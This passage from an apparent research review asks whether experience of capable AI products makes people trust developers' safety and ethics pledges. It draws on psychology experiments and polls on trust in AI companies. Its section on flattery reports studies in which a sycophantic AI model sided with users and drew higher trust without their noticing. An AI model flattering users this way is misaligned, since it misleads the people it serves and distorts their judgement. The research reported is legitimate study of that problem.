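A customer can also keep supporting a wrongdoer without excusing the wrongdoing. *Tip of the Hat, Wag of the Finger* (Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed, 2013) calls this moral decoupling, or admiring someone's performance while condemning their conduct. A voter who thought Bill Clinton's affair was wrong but irrelevant to his ability to govern was decoupling, while one who thought the affair wasn't so bad was rationalizing.

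To separate the two, Bhattacharjee and colleagues encouraged 121 people to think in one way or the other. Some read and wrote about statements arguing, for example, that personal actions should not affect assessments of job performance. Others did the same with statements that excused immoral acts, for example because people are under pressure. A control group read and wrote about humour. In what looked like an unrelated study, everyone then read about the visionary chief executive of a popular electronics company who had supported racist and sexist hiring policies.

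| What participants had thought about | Likelihood of continued support as a customer (0–100) | Chief executive's performance (1–7) | Immorality of his actions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating performance from morality | 75.1 | 5.82 | 6.22 |
| Excusing immoral acts | 74.0 | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Humour | 58.1 | 4.64 | 6.45 |

Both ways of thinking made people about equally willing to keep buying, but for different reasons. Those who had thought about excuses judged the hiring policies less immoral than the control group did. Those who had thought about separation judged the policies about as immoral as the control group did, but thought better of the chief executive's performance. Because the exercise largely gave participants the reasoning, it shows the effect of each way of thinking once someone adopts it, but not how often customers adopt either one unprompted.

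Another experiment gave 62 people a choice of arguments in defence of a baseball player or a state governor who had taken steroids or evaded tax. About 65% chose an argument that separated performance from morality, and they found their arguments easier to justify than the people who chose excuses did. A later experiment, which assigned participants one type of argument or the other, had the same result. The researchers think this is because someone who separates the two doesn't have to defend bad behaviour.

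People find it harder to separate someone's performance from their wrongdoing when the wrongdoing bears on the work. In a study of 89 people, support for a baseball player was 4.62 out of 7 if he had evaded tax and 3.19 if he had taken steroids. Support for a governor was 3.48 if he had evaded tax and 4.85 if he had taken steroids. Similarly, an accountant who uses an AI product for her ledgers might set aside the developer's failure to run a promised test for biological-weapons knowledge, since the test has no bearing on her work. She would find it much harder to set aside careless handling of her clients' files.

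Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for this reasoning outside the laboratory. They collected online comments about the golfer Tiger Woods, who had admitted to infidelity and was about to return to golf, and had three people rate 124 of them. In 63% of the comments, the writer at least somewhat excused his behavior, and in 59% the writer at least somewhat separated his golf from his morals. Separation better predicted how strongly a comment supported him.

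### Choosing competence over morality

Customers sometimes choose a skilled provider they know is immoral, without changing their view of the provider's morals. In *Doing Well vs. Doing Good*, Kirmani, Hamilton and Thompson (2017) ran a trivia game in which participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer and chose an adviser to help when they were stuck. One adviser had behaved immorally but was right 86% of the time, while the other was morally upstanding and right 55% of the time. The immoral adviser's help was worth only about 15 cents more per question, but 64% of participants chose him.

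MarketingProfs' *Do Consumers Care More About Businesses' Competence or Morality?* reported that in another of the researchers' studies, most of 382 participants preferred a highly competent but morally deficient personal trainer to a more moral, less competent one. But 73% chose the moral trivia adviser when the researchers described him as coming from a poor family and having a passion for learning. The same description did not make participants more likely to choose the immoral adviser.

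Kirmani and colleagues predicted that consumers would choose competence when the provider's immorality didn't directly harm them, even if they liked the moral provider better, and their experiments supported this. Outside such situations, psychologists have generally found that people care more about morality than competence when they judge others. *Which Agent Do You Prefer* (Kirmani and Hamilton, 2010), an earlier outline of the project, gave the example of an estate agent who sells many houses but sometimes hides their faults from buyers. A seller might even profit from that dishonesty. Kirmani and Hamilton also predicted that customers would put more weight on competence when they were in a hurry or had a lot on their minds.

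The 64% who picked the immoral adviser had read that he wasn't honest, but chose him because they wanted the money. Someone who saw only their choices could easily mistake this for trust.

Kirmani and colleagues also analysed Yelp reviews of doctors, mechanics, hair stylists and other service providers, and found that 88% mentioned competence and 18% mentioned morality. The gap may reflect what customers can judge as much as what they value. A driver can tell whether the car starts after a repair, but often can't tell whether it needed the new part.

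### From good deeds to good products

The best-known research on company halo effects examines how a company's good conduct, usually described as corporate social responsibility (CSR), affects people's other beliefs about it, rather than whether its skill makes it seem honest.

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Chernev and Blair, 2015) found that a company's good deeds can make its products seem to work better, even when consumers try the products themselves. Kellogg Insight's *You Can Taste the Benevolence* (2015) describes the experiments. Some participants learned that a winery gave part of each sale to the American Heart Association, or that the maker of a teeth whitener had donated to UNICEF. They rated the wine and the whitening results more highly than participants who had heard nothing about donations.

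The effect was stronger among inexperienced wine drinkers, presumably because they were less able to judge the wine on their own. Donations improved people's opinion of a hair-loss treatment only if they believed the company donated out of benevolence rather than self-interest. Chernev suggested that companies would do better to let others report their good deeds than to advertise them, which fits Reimann and colleagues' results on boasting.

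Smith, Read and López-Rodríguez (2010), in *Consumer Perceptions of Corporate Social Responsibility*, examined whether one good deed makes people expect others. They had 165 students in France read about a printer manufacturer that, depending on the group, had a programme to help the environment, its local community, its customers or its employees, or had no such programme. Students who read about one programme expected the company to do other good things of the same kind. For example, they thought a company that recycled its printer cartridges was more likely to have eco-friendly factories. Only the employee programme, which included free childcare, raised expectations about other kinds of conduct.

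Smith and colleagues then tried 12 more ambitious programmes on 520 students. Of 36 ratings of other kinds of conduct, 34 were higher than the control group's. But all 36 comparisons used the same control group, so an unusually sceptical one would have increased every difference. Eight differences were individually significant under a stricter test that allows for this. After learning of one good deed, people seem to assume others, but less reliably when those are of a different kind.

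The accountant might make a similarly favorable guess after watching her assistant refuse to forge an invoice. Smith and colleagues noted that such guesses can partly reflect a real link between traits (true halo) and partly an imagined one (illusory halo).

These findings don't establish the reverse, that good products make companies seem ethical. Mattavelli and colleagues found that good behaviour carried over equally in both directions, but they studied judgements of behaviour, not of companies. Smith and colleagues cite research by Luchs and others in which consumers expected ethical products to work less well. Someone who believes that might wonder whether a company had compromised its ethics to make an excellent product.

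None of the company studies above varied only how well a product works and then measured how ethical the company seemed. Published experiments of that kind are hard to find. Reimann and colleagues came closest, but most participants in their Study 1A thought of the television seller as an individual rather than an organisation.

Other researchers have studied quality and responsibility together for different purposes. Sen and Bhattacharya (2001) treated product quality as something that affects how customers respond to a company's corporate social responsibility, not as a cause of its ethical reputation. In *Quality or Responsibility?*, Huang (2015) tested how companies' operational and social performance affected brand trust and advocacy, which could both rise because a brand seems reliable, whatever people think of its ethics. Madden, Roth and Dillon (2012), in *Global product quality and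 corporate social responsibility perceptions*, looked for halo effects between perceptions of quality and responsibility across countries, using the car industry.

Older evidence suggests that success improves a company's general reputation. Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's Most Admired Companies*, showed that past financial results heavily influenced *Fortune* magazine's ratings of large American corporations. The link was far weaker in later ratings. Profit also differs from product quality. A profitable company may really be better run, so these ratings have the same ambiguity as Thorndike's ratings of soldiers.

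### What each explanation predicts

Halo, rationalization and decoupling can all leave a company with loyal customers, but they make different predictions about what those customers believe.

| Explanation | Before people know of any wrongdoing | After they learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | A good product makes the company seem more ethical | The company's skill seems lower too, since the ratings move together |
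| Moral rationalization | No prediction | People who want the product judge the wrong less serious |
| Moral decoupling | No prediction | People judge the wrong as serious as before and still admire the product |

Suppose the accountant learns that the developer released a model without running a test it had promised. If she believed the pledge because of a halo effect, the news should also make her wonder whether the assistant is as good as she thought. If she rationalizes, she will say the test was probably a formality, and the more she depends on the assistant, the more readily she should say so. If she decouples, she will condemn the broken promise but keep using the assistant.

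Whether she renews her subscription wouldn't distinguish between the last two, just as continued support was almost equally likely in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' two groups. A researcher would need to ask her separately how wrong the company's conduct was and how good its product is. To detect a halo effect, the researcher would also need to have asked both her and people with a worse assistant, before the news came out, whether they believed the pledge.

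## Experiments with AI assistants: does capability raise moral trust?

A few researchers have varied what an AI assistant can do, or how it behaves, and then asked people how honest and well-meaning it seems. Nearly all of them asked about the assistant, not the company behind it. Someone can find a chatbot honest without having any view on whether its developer tests for dangerous abilities, so most of these experiments offer only indirect evidence about whether people believe developers' safety claims.

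### One function or three

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* describes an experiment that measured ability, integrity and benevolence separately. In July 2026, Chenchen Mao and three colleagues at Lehigh University recruited 270 American Reddit users to try what they called a new AI assistant for the site. Participants installed a browser extension and opened a discussion about updated COVID-19 vaccines, with the assistant's panel beside the post. For about half of them, the panel showed only a summary of the post. For the others, it also showed topic tags and a fact-check. Within each group, about half also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. Everyone saw the same post and comments, and the researchers had prepared the assistant's text in advance.

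Participants then rated the assistant's ability (for example, whether it had the expertise to analyse the post), integrity (whether it was honest and unbiased) and benevolence (whether it had their best interests in mind). On seven-point scales, the averages were 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence, so participants distinguished between the three qualities.

| Rating of the assistant | Effect of showing three functions instead of one | Link with how intelligent participants thought it was |
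|---|---|---|
| Breadth (how many things it can do) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Intelligence | 0.13 | – |
| Ability | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Benevolence | 0.04 | 0.36 |

*All figures are standardized coefficients, where 0 means no relationship.*

Participants were randomly assigned to see more or fewer functions. Since about half saw each version, doubling an effect of showing more functions gives roughly the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The groups were about 0.8 standard deviations apart on breadth, but only about 0.18 apart on integrity and 0.08 on benevolence.

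Only the effect on breadth was statistically reliable. The effect on intelligence would have been significant as a single test, but it was not after the researchers corrected for running 12. If neither feature had any effect, 12 independent tests at the usual threshold would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. The explanations had no reliable effect on any rating, although three-quarters of the people who saw one remembered it.

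### Why the ratings rise together

Participants who thought the assistant more intelligent also thought it more honest and more concerned for their interests. This pattern fits the accountant's inference, but it comes from comparing participants' answers with one another, and several other things could produce it.

Seeming intelligent may make an assistant seem honest. Someone who finds the assistant honest could also take its fact-check more seriously and conclude that it is intelligent. Or something else, such as a participant's general attitude to AI, could affect both ratings. If people who are enthusiastic about AI gave the assistant high marks for everything and people who dislike AI gave it low marks, ratings of intelligence and honesty would be strongly correlated even if a more intelligent assistant changed no one's view of its honesty.

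The questions about intelligence and integrity also overlapped. Participants rated intelligence on five pairs of adjectives, including "irresponsible" and "responsible", so anyone who thought the assistant responsible scored it higher on intelligence and probably on integrity too.

Random assignment deals with these problems by spreading enthusiasts and sceptics about evenly across both groups, so the display would have been the cause of any clear difference in honesty ratings. The group that saw three functions rated the assistant slightly more honest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

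This result doesn't rule out an effect of capability on moral trust. Suppose showing more functions made the assistant seem broader, which made it seem more intelligent, which in turn made it seem more honest. Multiplying the three coefficients (0.40 × 0.60 × 0.49) gives an expected effect on integrity of about 0.12. The researchers observed 0.09, and their results are compatible with anything from about −0.03 to 0.21, so the experiment can't distinguish this causal chain from no effect. They had chosen a sample large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but an effect passed through three links would be much smaller.

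The number of functions is also a poor measure of capability, because an assistant can do three things badly. The accountant values hers because it gets the ledgers right. The three-function panel also contained more text, and fact-checking might make an assistant seem honest however well it does the task. Participants saw the assistant once, beside one post on a contentious subject, and had little chance to test it on anything else.

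It is also hard to separate cause from effect in surveys of regular AI users. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Students' overall trust in ChatGPT correlated with their ratings of its expertise (0.55) and its handling of ethical risk (0.44). Frequent users rated it higher on both. Good experiences may have increased their trust, but Bouyzourn and Birch noted that people who already trust the tool may be more inclined to use it.

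### Flattery raises both kinds of trust

One experiment shows that an AI model's flattery, a trait separate from capability, can raise ratings of both its quality and its morality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied AI models that flatter users by taking their side. They first gave 11 models posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. On average, the models' replies described the writer as not at fault in 51% of cases.

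In the first of two experiments on people, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the second, 800 participants chatted with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed one version of the AI, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

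Participants rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality in both experiments. Performance trust, which covered whether the AI was capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous, was 6% higher in the first experiment and 8% higher in the second. Moral trust, which covered whether it was truthful and considerate and had integrity, was 6% and 9% higher, respectively. Participants said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering AI again.

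Both versions in the live chat ran on the same model, so a difference in underlying capability can't explain the result. Flattery raised the AI's ratings for both ability and morality, but a researcher who saw only the ratings might conclude that better answers had made it seem more moral. Likewise, if the accountant's assistant praises her spreadsheets, she may come to think it more skilful and more honest than it is.

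Like Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the live chat had no neutral version, so the critical AI may have caused some of the gap by lowering trust. Participants did not seem to notice the bias, since they called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

### Warnings and labels

If flattery inflates trust, warning people about it might lower that trust. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering AI about a real conflict. One group saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A second saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. A third saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, and a fourth saw no banner.

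The two warnings about flattery lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered performance trust by 0.11. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. None of the banners clearly changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Their answers about trust were therefore a poor guide to how much the AI affected them. Similarly, a customer might tell a pollster she doubts a developer's promises and still give its assistant her clients' files. To measure how much she relies on a promise, researchers would need to watch her make a decision that depends on it.

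The drop of 0.18 standard deviations that Ibrahim and colleagues found is as large as the gap in perceived integrity between the Reddit users who saw one function and those who saw three. Only the drop was statistically significant, because Ibrahim and colleagues had about 650 people in each group and the Reddit experiment had about 135.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on whether it helps to call AI "trustworthy". The 478 participants read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three scenarios about driver assistance that used the same term. Those who read "trustworthy" agreed more that such technologies would be easy to learn and that they "care about our well-being", although the researchers had expected the word to make the technology seem less benevolent.

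The word "trustworthy" had no detectable effect on how competent people thought the technology was, whether they thought it would take advantage of its users, how much they trusted it in general, or whether they intended to use it. It did affect how benevolent they thought the technology was, but Dorsch and Deroy acknowledged that participants might have been responding to the wording of the definition, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

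### Changing how well the AI performs

Two other experiments varied something closer to capability than the number of functions. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to judge a tool that appeared to translate a text from English into Chinese and back. The researchers had prepared the results beforehand. ChatGPT produced one version, which was easy to read but dropped much of the original, and a researcher revised it into a second version that kept more of it.

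When the texts were simple stories, people rated the more faithful translation 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the tool that produced it was more intelligent and trusted it more to translate well. When the texts came from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, people rated the quality of the translations almost identically, even though they could see the original beside the translation. The translations still differed in quality, but people apparently could not recognise the difference in difficult prose. An accountant who can check a ledger might likewise struggle to judge an assistant's summary of tax law, in which case a better model would do little to improve her opinion of its maker.

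Mao and colleagues also asked how comfortable participants would be entering personal information into the tool. Their comfort depends partly on who handles the data, so this question comes closer than the others to measuring trust in a company. The better translations made no reliable difference to this comfort, even for the simple stories. However, the team collected ratings of the two versions at different times between August 2023 and February 2025 instead of randomly assigning people to them, and attitudes to AI may have changed in between.

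In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) measured trust by how much money people sent to another player. Each of 400 Americans received 10 tokens and could send any number of them. The researchers tripled this amount, and the other player then decided how much to return. They described this player as a human or an AI agent, with a skill rating of 1 or 10 out of 10. They also described the player as either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves.

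Participants sent an average of 5.56 tokens to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones. Intentions mattered about three times as much, with partners receiving 6.31 tokens and opponents 4.16. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that skill would matter more than intentions when the other player was an AI, but people were especially unwilling to trust an AI opponent, which received 3.47 tokens.

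Skill gives the sender little reason for confidence in this game if the other player is selfish, because a skilled, selfish player would keep the money. Yet the effect of skill did not detectably depend on the player's intentions. Participants may have let an impression of skill influence how they expected the player to treat them, which would be a small halo effect. They may also have thought only briefly about the decision, since each token was worth a penny.

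### Trust in the company

The published experiment closest to the accountant's case is Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, which measured trust in companies directly. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore graded fictional AI companies by how much they trusted them. Each description combined five facts about a company, and each fact came in three versions. Every participant graded 40 companies. The first 13 counted as practice, which left 16,200 grades.

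| Fact about the company | Best version | Increase in grade over the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Gives full explanations of how its AI works | 1.82 |
| Benevolence | Has a vision of the benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Standards | Follows international industry standards, not just its own | 0.62 |
| Performance | Its AI works in standard and many complex environments | 0.14 |
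| Data | Trains its AI on a small dataset designed for the task | 0.02 |

A company with the best-performing technology scored only 0.14 points higher than one with the worst, less than a tenth of the gain from full explanations. If people inferred that a company is good because its products are, as the accountant does, we might expect a much larger difference.

This result is limited evidence for two reasons. Even the worst-performing technology worked in standard environments, and Prissé and colleagues suggested that participants expected to need nothing more. Participants also only read about the technology's performance, which is different from experiencing it, such as by having an AI find a duplicate invoice they had missed.

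The descriptions also covered how open and responsive each company was. The accountant may be prone to a halo effect in which people guess at facts they don't have, but these participants had the facts. They also saw them side by side, so they could decide which ones should matter. Stellar and Willer's studies suggest that without such a comparison, people may be swayed even by facts they would call irrelevant. Finally, the grades measured overall trust in each company, and the descriptions stated facts rather than promises that participants had to decide whether to believe.

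### The missing experiment

Mattavelli and colleagues found that competent acts make a person seem somewhat more moral. No one appears to have published an experiment in which people were given AI models of different quality and then asked whether they believed the developer's safety and ethics pledges, though one would be fairly easy to run.

Researchers could recruit office workers and randomly assign them a strong model or a weaker one, with the same interface and the same invented company name. For a few weeks, everyone would do the same tasks, such as reconciling accounts and finding errors in invoices. The translation experiment suggests choosing tasks whose results people can check, because otherwise they may not notice how good or bad their model is. The two models would also need to be equally polite, fast and willing to disagree with the user. If the stronger one flattered people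 more, any extra trust might come from the flattery.

A third group would use neither model. If users of the strong model believed the pledge more than users of the weak one, researchers could compare both with this group to tell whether the strong model had raised belief or the weak one had lowered it.

All three groups would then read the same pledge, with the same four promises as the accountant's: testing, security, stopping if a model became too dangerous, and openness about failures. Participants would estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely the company was to keep each promise. These estimates should come before any questions about the product's quality, so that participants don't adjust one answer to match the other. They would also rate the company's ability, integrity and benevolence separately. The researchers could reuse the question about whether developers put safety over profits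 from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. That survey measured trust in AI companies separately from trust in chatbots and other AI technologies.

People may not act on the trust they report, so participants should also face a choice. For example, each could receive a small bonus and decide whether to spend part of it to read an independent audit of the company before uploading a confidential file. Someone who believes the pledge has less reason to pay for the audit.

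The number of participants would depend on how small an effect the researchers wanted to detect. By a common approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/*d*² people per group. Suppose that people who have not used the product give the company a 30% chance of keeping its pledge, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If using the product made people as overconfident as the observer who moved from 30% to 56%, the difference would be about one standard deviation, and 15 people per group would be enough to detect it. A justified move from 30% to 34% would be only 0.16 standard deviations and would require about 625 people per group. A small experiment could therefore rule out overconfidence as large as the observer's, but studying modest changes in belief would take about 2,000 people in all.

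Participants could be justified in trusting a company's pledge more after using its product. To check, the researchers could ask them how many of 100 companies that keep such pledges would make a product this good, and how many of 100 that break them would. If a participant answers 60 and 50, her answers imply a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Suppose similar people who never used the product give the company a 30% chance of keeping its pledge. Her ratio would raise that to about 34%, so if she says 45%, her estimate is about 11 points higher than her own answers justify. Because she might choose those answers to defend what she already believes, it would be wise to put the same questions to people who have seen the product's results but have not yet read the pledge.

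Comparing belief in the four promises would also help, because a good product is better evidence about testing and security than about halting development or admitting failures. If belief in all four rose equally, a halo effect would be the more likely explanation.

Hiding the developer's name would keep existing opinions of well-known companies out of the results, but real customers know the name, and many have read about the company in the news. A second version of the experiment could name a real developer and use both a strong and a weak model from its range. If good performance raised belief in the pledge only when the company was unnamed, participants' existing opinions of the company would probably be outweighing their experience of its product.

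## What surveys show about use and trust

Surveys can't vary how well a product works, but they cover far more people than experiments and measure opinions of real companies. If good products led the public to believe developers' promises, trust in AI companies should have grown as the products improved and more people used them. In the United States, use has grown quickly, but most people still don't trust the companies.

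Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20%, and independent experts 43%.

Among the same respondents, 75% said AI was at least as good as humans at research. Even if everyone who trusted AI companies belonged to that group, they would make up only a fifth of it. So at least four in five people in the group didn't trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

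People can believe a company's pledge without trusting the company to make decisions. The accountant could be sure that her assistant's developer runs every test it promises and still want somebody else to write the rules. Other pollsters asked about developers' motives, which are more closely related to whether people believe the pledge. According to Good Morning America, a CNN poll in June 2026 found that 69% of Americans trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

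The same month, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure.

Verasight asked people who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. One answer was the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", which is much like the accountant's argument. 15% chose that answer, and 49% chose the government. Some of that 49% may think the companies are expert and honest but prefer to leave such decisions to an elected government.

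The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 adults in May 2026 about their views of AI companies (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). While 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and have developed impressive technology, only 13% agreed that they are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do. Another question found that 13% agreed the companies are upfront about risks, and 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy.

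### More use without more trust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used AI chatbots, up from a third in August 2024, but people had no more confidence in the companies than before. Morning Consult tracks trust in ten AI brands by asking whether people trust each one to do the right thing. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports on a survey, conducted with Bentley University, that asked about businesses in general.

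| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use AI chatbots | 33% (August 2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Laughlin | Use AI chatbots | 31% (May 2024) | 49% (April 2026) |
| Laughlin | Average net trust in ten AI brands | 12.1 (October 2025) | 8.5 (April 2026) |
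| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. The new wording leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the true increase may be larger than 16 points.

Whether trust has fallen depends on the starting date. Morning Consult's average was 6.2 in January 2025. It nearly doubled over nine months, while use was also growing, and then lost more than half of that gain. Laughlin notes that trust began to fall during a period of bad news about AI, including layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving leading chatbots.

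Gallup also asked how AI compares with people at various tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse than a person fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Trust in businesses' use of AI was still a little higher in 2026 than in 2023, so perceived capability and trust both rose over the full three years and diverged only in the last one. The trust question also covered any business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, and few of those develop models themselves.

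Young adults are the clearest case of heavy use with little trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, twice the share among older people. But 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

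Verasight's results are similar. Among adults under 30, 16% never used AI tools, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 53% of the under-30s thought that AI companies proposed regulations mainly for their own benefit, compared with 39% of those 65 and over. Part of this gap exists because fewer young people were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, it narrows to about 71% against 64%.

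Age groups differ in many ways besides how much they use AI. Laughlin points out that Gen Z tends to trust consumer brands less in general, although the gap is unusually wide for AI. Average net trust in AI brands was 4.1 among Gen Z and 17.7 among millennials.

### What a national average can hide

These results count against a simple halo effect across the public, in which anyone who sees AI improve also comes to think better of its makers' ethics. If this effect were widespread and nothing else had changed, trust should have kept rising through the spring of 2026.

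But other things did change, and they could hide an effect among users. Suppose that taking up a chatbot raised net trust in AI brands by 10 points among new users. Even if all 18 points of growth in use that Morning Consult found had come between October 2025 and April 2026, the new users would have added only 1.8 points to the national average. If bad news had also lowered net trust by 5.4 points among everybody, the result would be the 3.6-point fall that Morning Consult recorded. The accountant reads the same headlines as everyone else, and might trust her assistant's developer less than she did last year but more than she would if she had never used the assistant.

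Politics also had a large effect. Net trust in AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed close to 18 among Republicans. Pew's overall figure stayed at 59%, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Both parties' voters had access to the same chatbots, so product quality is unlikely to explain the split.

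The gap between the 24% who called AI companies innovative and the 13% who called them sincere is just as hard to interpret. At least 46% of the people who called the companies innovative (11 of the 24 percentage points) did not also call them sincere. That fits moral decoupling, although these people may simply have had no view about sincerity. But the other 54% might all have called the companies sincere. In that case, everyone who called them sincere also called them innovative, which would be a very strong link between the two beliefs. Morning Consult would have to report how the same individuals answered both questions to show how far the two groups overlap.

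Many people also have no opinion of AI brands for a halo effect to change. When Morning Consult asked adults about leading AI brands in March and April 2026, an average of 58% answered "don't know" or "no opinion" for each brand. The figure was 73% for Anthropic and 80% for xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. The share was about 20 points higher among people who didn't use AI. The opinions these people eventually form could depend heavily on the first product they try or the first scandal they hear about.

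### Users and non-users

The accountant's inference starts from experience of a product, so it makes sense to compare users with non-users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Among those who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it.

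For ChatGPT, the gap between users and non-users was 24 points. Since 54% of non-users ranked it in their top three, about 78% of users must have done so. ChatGPT and Claude users were therefore about equally likely to rank their own assistant highly, and Claude's gap was wider because a smaller share of its non-users ranked it in their top three.

Claude did better when Zou counted only people who had ranked both platforms being compared, with 59% placing it above ChatGPT and 66% placing it above Gemini. But a ranking doesn't show how much anyone trusts a company, because a person who distrusts all eight platforms in the survey can still name the three they distrust least. Only 35% to 37% of each major platform's users expressed trust in AI in general, so some people probably ranked the platforms this way.

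Many of them also knew little about what the companies did. More than 80% were concerned about the use of their conversation data, but about 60% didn't know whether the company behind their assistant trained its models on their conversations. If they trusted the company with their data, most did so without knowing one of the main ways it used the data.

Zou, who works for the marketing-analytics company Profound, wrote in the paper's summary that users' trust comes from use rather than reputation. Zou is more cautious in the conclusion, acknowledging that a survey taken at one moment can't show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it (known as selection).

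Selection alone could produce the whole gap. In Zou's sample, about 43% of the people who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. At the same rate, a group of 1,000 people who had heard of it would include about 430 who had used it in the past month.

| | Use Claude | Don't use Claude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank it in their top three | 327 | 234 | 561 |
| Don't | 103 | 336 | 439 |
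| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

The table fits two plausible explanations. If using Claude causes trust, then use raised the share who trust it from 41% to 76%. But it's also possible that all 1,000 people had decided whether to trust Claude before any of them tried it, and that using it changed no one's mind. In that case, 58% of those who trusted Claude went on to use it, compared with 23% of those who didn't.

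Non-users' explanations show that distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users in a Pew survey why they didn't use chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about what would happen to their personal information for 54%, and distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45%. In a University of South Carolina survey, lack of trust was the top reason for avoiding ChatGPT.

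In Anthropic's survey, about 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They were more likely than other people to trust AI companies, but they also had more trust in every other institution in the survey. Finding an AI product useful gives people no obvious reason to trust their state government more, so it is more likely that trusting people take up AI sooner, or that both tendencies have another cause. These heavy users tended to be young, urban, employed and educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

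Despite their trust, 74% of the heavy users wanted the government to have a role in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. This may mean that they don't regard the companies' promises as a substitute for rules. But they also trusted the government more than other people did, which could have raised their support for regulation and offset any drop caused by greater trust in the companies.

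Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times for *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (2026). People with consistently higher political trust, especially in the European Union, had markedly more positive attitudes to AI. If trusting people are also more likely to use AI, comparing users with non-users partly means comparing trusting people with wary ones.

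Comparing only users doesn't solve this. In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) measured trust in AI and trust in large technology companies separately among 11,259 people who had used AI. Positive attitudes to AI consistently predicted both. This could be a halo effect, in which liking the technology leads people to trust its makers, but trust in the companies could equally have made people more positive about AI. The ratings in the Reddit experiment by Mao and colleagues had the same ambiguity.

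Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don’t trust it* found a persistent gap in trust between people who had used ChatGPT and people who hadn't. If using ChatGPT had created that gap, trust across the whole population should have risen as the number of users grew. Instead, the share who agreed that AI software is trustworthy stayed between 26% and 35%, with no upward trend after the end of 2023. This is only slight evidence that the gap arose because people who already trusted AI became users, since use could also have raised trust while bad news lowered it.

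### Which companies people trust

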